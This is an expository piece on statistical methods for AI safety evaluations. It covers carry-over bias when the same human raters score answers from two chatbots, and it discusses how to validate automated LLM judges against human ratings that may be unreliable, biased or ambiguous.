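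Ho and Min suggest a related design called sequential randomisation, in which chance decides the second condition regardless of the first, so some raters would see two answers from the same model. In an AB/BA design, anyone who reads B second has just read A, so the evaluator can't separate the effect of reading B from the effect of having read A. With sequential randomisation, the evaluator can include the previous model in a regression to separate them. In their simulations, this design recovered the true effect when the first treatment had changed the participants, while simple analyses of a counterbalanced design did not. They warn that the regression must describe the carry-over correctly. In the harm example, if contrast depends on the difference between neighbouring answers, a plain average from this design would be 1.2.

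### Why testing for carry-over first is unsound

Many researchers check for carry-over before pooling. They compare the difference in the first scores with the difference in the second scores. If the two differ significantly, they use only the first scores. Otherwise, they pool all the data. Liu and Zhang argue against this procedure for two reasons, although it seems cautious.

One problem is low power. The analyst estimates the gap by, in effect, adding each rater's two scores and comparing the totals between the two orders. In the contrast example, the totals average 5.4 for raters who see the harmless answer first and 4.6 for the others, a gap of 0.8. Each total counts the rater's severity twice, so differences in severity between raters make the estimate noisy. Severity cancels in the pooled difference because one score is subtracted from the other.

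Suppose 50 raters each score one harmful and one harmless answer to the same prompt, with 25 raters in each order. With the standard deviations used earlier (0.5 for severity and 0.8 for noise), the standard errors are:

| Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Pooled difference | 0.16 |
| Difference in first scores | 0.27 |
| Carry-over gap | 0.43 |

The test would miss a real gap of 0.8 about 53% of the time. After a miss, the evaluator would pool the scores and report a difference of about 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 1.7, which excludes the true difference of 1.0. Using the first scores alone, the evaluator would have detected that difference about 96% of the time.

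Liu and Zhang show that this is a general problem. If raters' two scores are positively correlated and the gap is no larger than the effect, the carry-over test always has less power than a simple test of the first scores. A study large enough to detect a worrying gap can therefore detect the effect from the first scores alone. They also tried the carry-over test on 453 people's answers to a question about government spending, given on a three-point scale. Its result was not significant even after they subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone in one order.

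The confidence intervals are also too narrow for this two-step procedure. In simulations based on the same survey, 95% intervals contained the true effect only 92.4% of the time when there was no gap. About one time in 20, the test finds a gap that doesn't exist. This tends to happen when the first scores are unusually far off by chance, and the analyst then relies on those scores. With a gap of 0.19 points, the intervals contained the true effect as little as 43.3% of the time.

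A larger study does not necessarily help. In a simulation based on another experiment, coverage fell to about 37% as the sample grew, because the pooled interval became narrower around the wrong value. Coverage recovered only when the study was so large that the test nearly always detected the gap and the analyst discarded the second scores. The problem was already known in medicine, where the statistician P. R. Freeman concluded in 1989 that the two-step analysis of such trials was too misleading for practical use.

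Ho and Min are more favourable to comparing the two positions as a quick check, but they agree that it is inconclusive. The differences found in the two positions can diverge by chance or match because two biases offset each other. The comparison is worth publishing, but it shouldn't determine which result is reported as the main one.

### How large a gap would change the conclusion?

Liu and Zhang recommend that researchers explain in advance why they expect the average carry-over to be about the same in both directions, then report how large the difference would have to be to overturn the result. Researchers don't have to argue that there is no carry-over. Even so, the case is hard to make when one answer is much more harmful than the other, because contrast would push their scores in opposite directions. It is easier if raters see something else between the answers or never see two answers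 to the same prompt.

For a pooled result that is significant at the 5% level, the smallest gap that would make it non-significant is:

smallest gap = 2 × (pooled difference − 1.96 × standard error)

This applies when the difference is positive and the gap is in the same direction. With the example's pooled difference of 1.4 and standard error of 0.16, the gap would have to reach 2.2 points to put the conclusion that one answer is more harmful in doubt. A gap that large is hard to imagine when the models differ by a point or so, so that conclusion is secure. The size of the difference is less certain. If the evaluator considers any gap from −0.8 to 0.8 plausible, the true difference could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.8, even before allowing for random error.

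A pooled difference of 0.4 with the same standard error is also significant, but a gap of only 0.17 points would make it non-significant. Safety evaluators often compare models this close together, so even a weak contrast effect could determine whether their result is significant.

To see what gaps are typical, Liu and Zhang reanalysed 25 significant comparisons from eight political science papers. The estimated gap averaged 35% of the pooled effect, while overturning a result would take an average of 117%, so most findings look safe. For a pooled harm difference of 0.4 points, a 35% gap would be 0.14 points, just below the 0.17 needed to overturn the result. But the 35% figure comes from people's opinions on subjects such as government spending, and the gap in any one study is hard to estimate. The figure is a reasonable starting point for a safety study, but it doesn't show that the study's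 own gap is small.

They also recommend a regression that handles groups of unequal size:

score = b0 + b1 × model + b2 × position + b3 × model × position + error

Here "model" is 1 for the harmful answer and 0 for the harmless one, and "position" is 0 for the first score and 1 for the second. The difference in first scores is b1, the gap is b3, and the pooled difference is b1 + b3/2. The standard errors must account for each rater giving two scores. Publishing b1 and b3 along with the pooled difference shows readers how much the result depends on the second scores.

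### What large survey experiments found

Researchers can measure the combined effect of repeated questions by randomly assigning some people to answer once and others to answer twice. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) did this in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* with 13,163 US adults from three survey panels, who each took part in six experiments. Three experiments compared two versions of a question, such as support for spending on "welfare" or on "assistance to the poor", and people in the repeated condition answered both. The other three measured opinions before and after people read information.

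Asking people twice shrank the effects by 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). An influential 2021 study with far fewer participants had found no significant change. In the three experiments that compared versions of a question, which are closest to an AB/BA rating study, the estimated reduction was 14.9% and not statistically significant. In one of their nine results, from one panel, the effect of a drug clinic's distance from people's homes was instead 76.5% larger when people answered both versions.

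By Liu and Zhang's formula, a pooled effect about 15% too small means the effect is about 30% smaller among second answers than among first answers. This looks more like assimilation than contrast, and people may have been trying to keep their answers consistent. In the before-and-after experiments, effects shrank by 54% among people who correctly recalled whether their answer had changed, and by only 2% among the rest. The researchers treat this as suggestive because they asked about recall after the experiment, and the experiment could have affected who recalled correctly.

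If safety raters behaved the same way, a within-subject study would make an unsafe model look closer to a safe one. However, the survey respondents gave their own opinions on nearly the same question twice, so changing their answer could seem inconsistent. A safety rater judges two different texts and has no such reason to give them similar scores. The survey results are good evidence that repetition can noticeably change an effect, but weak evidence about the direction of that change in safety ratings.

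In the experiments that compared versions of a question, repeated measurement reduced the median standard error by 57.9% with the same number of people. Jordan and colleagues simulated an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, assuming that repeated measurement shrinks effects by 20% and halves standard errors. With about 400 people, the repeated design detected the effect 89% of the time, compared with 52% for separate groups, and its estimates were closer to the true value on average. With about 1,600 people, the two designs were equally accurate.

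### Same raters or separate groups?

Ho and Min advise against counterbalanced within-subject designs for estimating average effects unless practical constraints require them. Liu and Zhang, like Jordan and colleagues, favour within-subject designs in most cases. They disagree partly because Ho and Min want an unbiased estimate, whereas the others accept some bias to gain precision, especially when the goal is to learn which of two conditions scores higher.

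For safety ratings, the number of raters will often determine which estimate to use. In the example with 50 raters, the pooled difference is closer to the truth on average than the difference between separate groups in which each person gives one score, unless the carry-over gap exceeds about 0.43 points. With 500 raters, that limit falls to about 0.14 points, because adding raters reduces random error but not the bias from carry-over.

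The case for using the same raters is much stronger with three experts. In the earlier comparison of A and B, the standard error was 0.42 with separate groups of three and 0.09 with the same three raters. Carry-over bias would have to reach about 0.4 points to make the within-subject design as inaccurate as separate groups. A study that depends on a few psychiatrists should therefore nearly always have each of them rate every model.

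Separate groups are better when raters are plentiful and the size of the difference matters, or when the claim is about one model's level of harm. They are also safer when one model's answers are disturbing enough to affect how a rater judges everything afterwards. Jordan and colleagues make a similar exception for very sensitive subjects, because asking about them repeatedly may distress people, cause some to drop out and encourage others to give answers they think the researchers want.

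Evaluators can often reduce carry-over while still comparing the models within each rater. For example, one rater could score A's answers to odd-numbered prompts and B's answers to even-numbered ones, while another rater does the opposite. Each rater scores both models but never sees two answers to the same prompt, which should weaken direct contrast. Each rater's severity still cancels in the comparison, and prompt difficulty cancels when the evaluator combines the two raters' scores.

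Breaks help with fatigue and may let the memory of a shocking answer fade. Ho and Min recommend a longer gap, or washout period, between treatments whose effects fade with time. But a break doesn't undo learning. A rater who learned from the first model's answers to look for wrong doses will still look for them the next day.

Filler items are answers that don't count towards the results, such as ordinary harmless ones. If every scored answer follows similar filler, the filler shifts both models' scores in much the same way, so the shift largely cancels when the scores are compared. Fourteen of the 33 papers that Liu and Zhang reviewed used a comparable design, giving everyone the same experience before showing them different versions. However, a filler item before every answer doubles the reading. More separation also isn't always better. Jordan and colleagues found that effects shrank slightly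 more when other questions came between the two measurements, although those questions often belonged to other repeated experiments. They still recommend some unrelated content where there is room for it.

Practice items are the best way to help raters who are still learning what counts as a high score. Before the real session, everyone rates the same set of answers, from harmless to severe, and the evaluator discards the scores. This makes early ratings in the session more comparable with later ones, but it won't stop raters from comparing neighbouring answers.

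Evaluators can also let raters revise their scores at the end. In *PTOLEMY*, Wootton, Bromley and Setlur (2026) had 12 people try three versions of a data-analysis tool in counterbalanced order, then review their ratings of all three together. Revision lets people correct a score they gave before seeing the alternatives. It also makes comparison part of the task, so evaluators should keep the original scores if they want to know how people rated each item on its own.

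### How a long rating session differs

Liu and Zhang proved their results for two-period designs, but a safety rater may score 100 answers in a session, which changes the problem in several ways.

If each rater sees the answers in a separate random order, both models' answers follow A and B about equally often. A long shuffled session is therefore close to strongly balanced without any special design, and carry-over that depends only on the previous answer almost cancels when the evaluator compares the models. But if contrast depends on the difference between neighbouring answers, such a session would still give 1.4 in the harm example, no better than the AB/BA design. In practice the effect may be weaker, because neighbouring answers usually respond to different prompts and are harder to compare.

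The effects of earlier answers can also build up. By the fiftieth answer, a rater has formed an idea of what is normal from all the answers so far, not just the previous one. If all the raters have seen a similar mixture, this standard affects both models alike. But adding a third, much more dangerous model to the session can change A's and B's scores, even though their answers are the same.

A long session also provides very little data for a first-period estimate. Only each rater's first answer is free of carry-over, so 30 raters provide just 30 such scores. An evaluator comparing two models can get more by giving each rater a block of answers from one model and then a block from the other, say 25 from A and then 25 from B, with the order reversed for half the raters. Comparing the first blocks gives a between-subject estimate based on 750 scores from 30 raters. However, any change in raters'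 standards during the first block affects the whole second block, so a block design is more exposed to lasting carry-over than a shuffled one.

When political scientists ask people to make many choices in a row, they check whether the effects are the same in early and late tasks. Safety evaluators could do this by comparing the difference between A and B in the first ten answers with the difference in the last ten. Finding no significant change would not prove that carry-over is absent, for the same reasons as in the two-period test. For this check, evaluators need to record the order in which each rater saw the answers and release it with the scores.

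## What happens when human ratings become the reference for automated judges?

An automated judge can score every answer in a fresh session, so it avoids the carry-over effects that human raters are prone to. But developers usually decide whether to trust a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings. If those ratings are unreliable or measure the wrong thing, developers can approve a poor judge or reject a good one.

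### The usual check

Several people rate a sample of responses, and the evaluator combines their ratings into one label or score per response, usually by majority vote or averaging. A language model then rates the same sample. If its ratings agree well enough with the human ones, the evaluator uses the model to score the rest, which may be thousands of responses that no person will read.

Random error in the human ratings limits how well any judge can match them. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, the earlier correction for unreliable scores, rearranged, gives the correlation to expect:

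observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the human scores)

The true correlation is what the evaluator would find if neither set of scores contained random error. For a perfect judge, the true correlation and the judge's reliability are both 1, so the highest correlation to expect is the square root of the human reliability. The psychiatrist study by Jafari and colleagues gives these ceilings:

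| Human reference | Reliability | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One psychiatrist, boundaries only | 0.087 | 0.29 |
| One psychiatrist, all factors | 0.269 | 0.52 |
| Average of three psychiatrists | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Average of 11 psychiatrists (projected) | 0.802 | 0.90 |

A correlation of 0.60 with the average of the three psychiatrists would therefore imply a true correlation of 0.60/0.72, or 0.83. The same correlation with a reference whose reliability is 0.95 would imply only 0.62. These ceilings are probably a little low, because the reliabilities count differences in severity as error, even though constant differences don't reduce a correlation.

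A second human rater gives a rough idea of the highest agreement an automated judge can reach with the first. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited twelve language models as essay graders, using 1,400 English essays that each had scores from two trained people. Depending on the essay set, the two people's scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.77, and the best model's scores correlated with one person's at 0.51 to 0.69. On one set, the best model reached 0.69, while the second person reached only 0.62. If the two people were equally reliable, 0.62 is the reliability of one person's scores, and a perfect grader could have reached about 0.79, so the model's 0.69 still left room for improvement.

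### Agreement through shared bias

A judge can also agree with people because it makes the same mistakes. Suppose answers vary in harm and in rudeness, each with a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. Raters respond equally to both, with a noise variance of 0.5. An evaluator tries two judges with the same amount of noise:

| | Correlation with raters | Correlation with real harm |
|---|---|---|
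| Judge that also penalises rudeness | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Judge that scores only harm | 0.52 | 0.82 |

The judge that penalises rudeness does better on the usual check, although its scores measure harm less accurately. The raters' reliability is 0.80, so the evaluator would not see the problem in their agreement statistics.

This could easily happen, because developers train language models on human preferences and the models may learn the preference for a polished style. If a judge has learned one panel's rating habits, its correlation with that panel can exceed the ceiling in the table above, because its errors are related to theirs. Evaluators can find out what a judge responds to by giving it the edited answers described earlier, in which danger and tone vary separately.

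### When more than one label is defensible

The usual check also assumes that each response has one correct label. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a friend's accent and the chatbot writes a mild one. Whether the joke is toxic depends on whether the definition covers friendly teasing, which the instructions may not specify. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters have to choose one label in such cases.

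Suppose three of ten raters accept only "toxic", three accept only "not toxic" and four find both labels reasonable. When forced to choose, all four pick "not toxic":

| Question | "Toxic" | "Not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Which label is correct? | 3 raters | 7 raters |
| Which labels are reasonable? | 7 raters | 7 raters |

The majority label is "not toxic". A judge that accepts both labels but picks "toxic" when forced to choose one would count as wrong, while a judge that accepts only "not toxic" would count as right, even though seven of the ten raters think "toxic" is reasonable. A developer who wants to block anything most people could reasonably call toxic would end up with the less suitable judge.

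Guerdan and colleagues use the term "response set" for all the labels that a rater finds reasonable. They prove that response sets can be inferred from forced choices only if raters are instructed how to choose when several labels fit. In the example, the same 3–7 split would occur if no rater accepted both labels. They argue that raters should report every reasonable label and that whoever uses the judge should decide how to treat ambiguous cases. For example, a content filter might block a reply if at least half of the raters included "toxic", while a researcher might want a stricter rule.

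To measure the effect, the researchers had commercial language models rate items from 11 tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency. Each model rated every item ten times in each format. The existing human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets by assuming that some share of the people who had rejected a label would also have found it reasonable, and they varied that share. They then tested how well the judge that ranked first on each agreement measure would filter content or estimate how common a property was.

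In the published version, which covers nine models, judges chosen using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. In an example accompanying Guerdan's released code, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth in the usual check. The models also differed in how they resolved ambiguity. When a model had labelled a summary as not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

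The 31% figure is the largest loss, and it depends on the simulated human answers. The simulation also assumes that the share of people who would accept a second label is the same for every item in a task, which is unlikely if some items are clear and others are ambiguous. The study is good evidence that forced-choice ratings can lead people to select the wrong judge, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

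The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. For existing forced-choice data, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both forced choices and response sets for about 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. If only forced choices are available, they suggest comparing the full distribution of labels instead of the majority label. This worked nearly as well as response sets until the simulated share of people who would have accepted the other label reached about 20–30%.

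### Do judges beat people on contested items?

Evaluators often measure how well an automated judge agrees with the combined human score, then compare that with how well individual people agree with each other. This comparison favours the judge, because combining scores removes some of the random error from the score it is measured against. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed three sets of software-engineering ratings to see how much this matters. They compared the judge's score with the median of all the human scores, and each person's score with the median of the other people's scores. They also split the items by how closely people had agreed.

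Six volunteers had rated how well each of 400 descriptions of code changes explained the reason for the change. On the half that people disagreed about most, GPT-4 appeared to do better than people:

| Comparison on the contested descriptions | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| People with one another | 0.40 |
| Each person with the median of the others | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 with the median of all six | 0.63 |

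Most of GPT-4's lead came from the easier target, and the remaining 0.06 was not statistically significant. When He and colleagues used three of the six people to identify the contested items and the other three to score them, the lead was 0.03. GPT-4 still had a small but statistically significant advantage of 0.07 when compared directly with individual raters.

Selecting items because people disagreed about them also lowers the human score. Some items look contested only because one person made a slip, which counts against the people but not the judge. Three people had rated how completely each of 1,163 summaries described a piece of code. On the most contested summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the human median was 0.43 higher than the human baseline for both Java and Python. The researchers then put one of the human ratings in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the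 other two disagreed. The human "judge" led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead therefore can't be evidence of better judgement, since a human rater gets a similar lead from the same selection.

Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the human baseline on all three datasets, though the difference was not significant for the one on code readability. For the completeness of the Java summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement was 0.58 and the human baseline was 0.84. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the original judges. The main exceptions were systems that combine several AI agents or judging strategies to produce each score, and these matched the human baseline on readability. Ratings of code are only indirect evidence about ratings of harm, but both problems with the comparison are statistical and would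 arise with any subject.

### The suicide-risk judge

The suicide-risk judge that Bentley and colleagues tested agreed with the clinicians' majority verdicts slightly more (0.81) than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.77). These figures don't show that the judge was more consistent than a clinician, because the majority verdicts were easier to match than one clinician's ratings.

The published counts make it possible to estimate how the judge would have done as a fourth rater. If it used the four options about as often as the clinicians did, an agreement of 0.81 means that it differed from the consensus on about 62 of 450 verdicts. Its agreement with individual clinicians depends on which verdicts those were:

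| Where the judge differed from the consensus | Approximate agreement with individual clinicians |
|---|---|
| Only on verdicts where the clinicians were unanimous | 0.69 |
| Only on split verdicts, always siding with the outvoted clinician | 0.82 |

The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, which lies between the two, so the judge could have agreed with them less than that or slightly more. Publishing the judge's results separately for the 336 unanimous verdicts and the 113 two-to-one verdicts would settle most of this. It would also be useful for safety, because missing a danger that all three clinicians noticed is worse than taking a side when they disagree.

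### Testing a judge as a rater

Researchers can check an automated judge for the same faults they look for in a human rater. Sunkavalli's audit used 977 Portuguese essays as well as the English ones, and each model scored every essay three times. Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the scores, but added most of the remedies in the table later.

| Test | Result | Remedy |
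|---|---|---|
| Severity | Models' average scores for the same Portuguese essays spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale | Adjusting for each model's average error on 100 human-scored essays cut the typical error from 191 to 160 points |
| Halo | No good evidence that models show more than trained people do | Scoring each quality in a separate request roughly halved it |
| Repeatability | Nine models reached a reliability of 0.80 with one run, and the other three with two | More runs made scores steadier but not more accurate |
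| Change between versions | All five changes of version shifted severity, by 19 to 133 points | Rescoring the same 20 essays would usually detect four of the five shifts |

Correlation with human scores does not measure differences in severity. On the Portuguese essays, all twelve models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, although the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below them. On the English essays, the models' average scores spanned 15–33% of the scale, while the two trained people differed by about 1%.

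This matters most when a decision depends on a fixed cutoff. With a pass mark of 600, one model failed 56% of all essays even though their human scores were passing. Calibration cut that share to 10%, but the model then passed 16% of essays whose human scores were below the mark. Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the human scores, whose reliability is unknown. A developer who wants to claim that a chatbot's average harm score is below 2 would face the same problem. A single correction may not be enough, because the models were harsher on good essays than on weak ones in two of the four English essay sets, and the pattern was reversed in another.

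When the same version of a judge scores two models, its severity cancels out, as a human rater's does. If the judge changes in between, a difference in severity can look like a change in safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, about 13% of the scale. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, that would be about 0.5 points, more than the 0.4-point gap between models A and B in the earlier example. Evaluators can't always keep using the old version, since one of the twelve models became unavailable to Sunkavalli during the study. To compare results over time, they need to keep a fixed set of responses and have each new version of the judge score them.

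The halo result is an example of how easily such comparisons go wrong. Sunkavalli first compared the models' scores on Portuguese essays with people's scores on English ones, and the models seemed to show at least as much halo as people. When the models and two people scored the same English essays for the same qualities, no model showed more halo than the more susceptible person. Sunkavalli considers the question still open because the second comparison was not part of the original plan.

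Repeated scores from one automated judge also can't substitute for scores from several different judges. In the earlier calculation for models A and B, each rater's preference for one model's style had a variance of 0.03, compared with 0.08 for the real difference between the models. If an automated judge had preferences of that size, the generalizability coefficient could not exceed 0.08/(0.08 + 0.03), or 0.73, however many prompts it scored and however many times it scored each one. Adding different judges would help only to the extent that their preferences differ.

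### Are judges too unreliable, or more consistent than people?

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers adopted automated judges before establishing that the judges' scores were reliable or valid. Early studies mostly relied on correlations with human scores, and Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that the human scores were a sound reference. They also cite evidence that judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, and that judges confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance.

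As their main example, Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that checked an automated judge against SummEval, a collection of human-rated summaries that researchers often use for this purpose. The original annotators scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. One paper gave the judge a different definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3, and another gave no definition. The third used the original definition but described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. Any disagreement with the human scores could come from these changes instead of from the judge.

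If human ratings are unreliable, an automated judge's agreement with them is weak evidence of how well it scores, whether that agreement is high or low. Criticism of the ratings is therefore more persuasive as an argument against checking judges this way than as evidence that judges score badly.

The case for automated judges is partly practical. Sunkavalli collected about 110,000 responses from the models for roughly $460, and every available model scored every essay, which would be almost impossible with human raters. An evaluator can also rerun a judge months later to see whether a result holds, if the same version is still available, without its earlier scores influencing the new ones.

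Evidence about consistency is mixed. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured how much judges contradict themselves across a range of text-generation tasks, and they treat it as a serious problem. The essay graders were much more consistent. Part of the variation between runs comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. In the essay audit, temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of this variation, depending on the model. Developers can often lower the temperature, which would make scores more consistent but would not change the judge's severity or preferences.

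Repeated runs will not reveal some faults, such as position bias, because a judge that always picks the answer on the left will give the same verdict every time. *Reliability without Validity*, an audit of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements, found severe position bias in judges whose verdicts were highly repeatable. It also found that the judges' percent agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than their kappa, so percent agreement alone overstates how good they are.

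Evaluators can easily show an automated judge every pair of responses in both orders, whereas a person may remember the first showing. If evaluators count contradictory verdicts as ties, neither model gains from the position of its response. But a judge with a strong position bias will then produce many ties, which can hide real differences between the models.

An automated judge can be consistent without settling the cases on which people disagree. He et al. recommend claiming that a judge can replace people only for the tasks and levels of human agreement where it has proved reliable, and leaving contested items to human reviewers. To learn which kinds of response are contested, an evaluator still needs several people to rate a sample of each kind.
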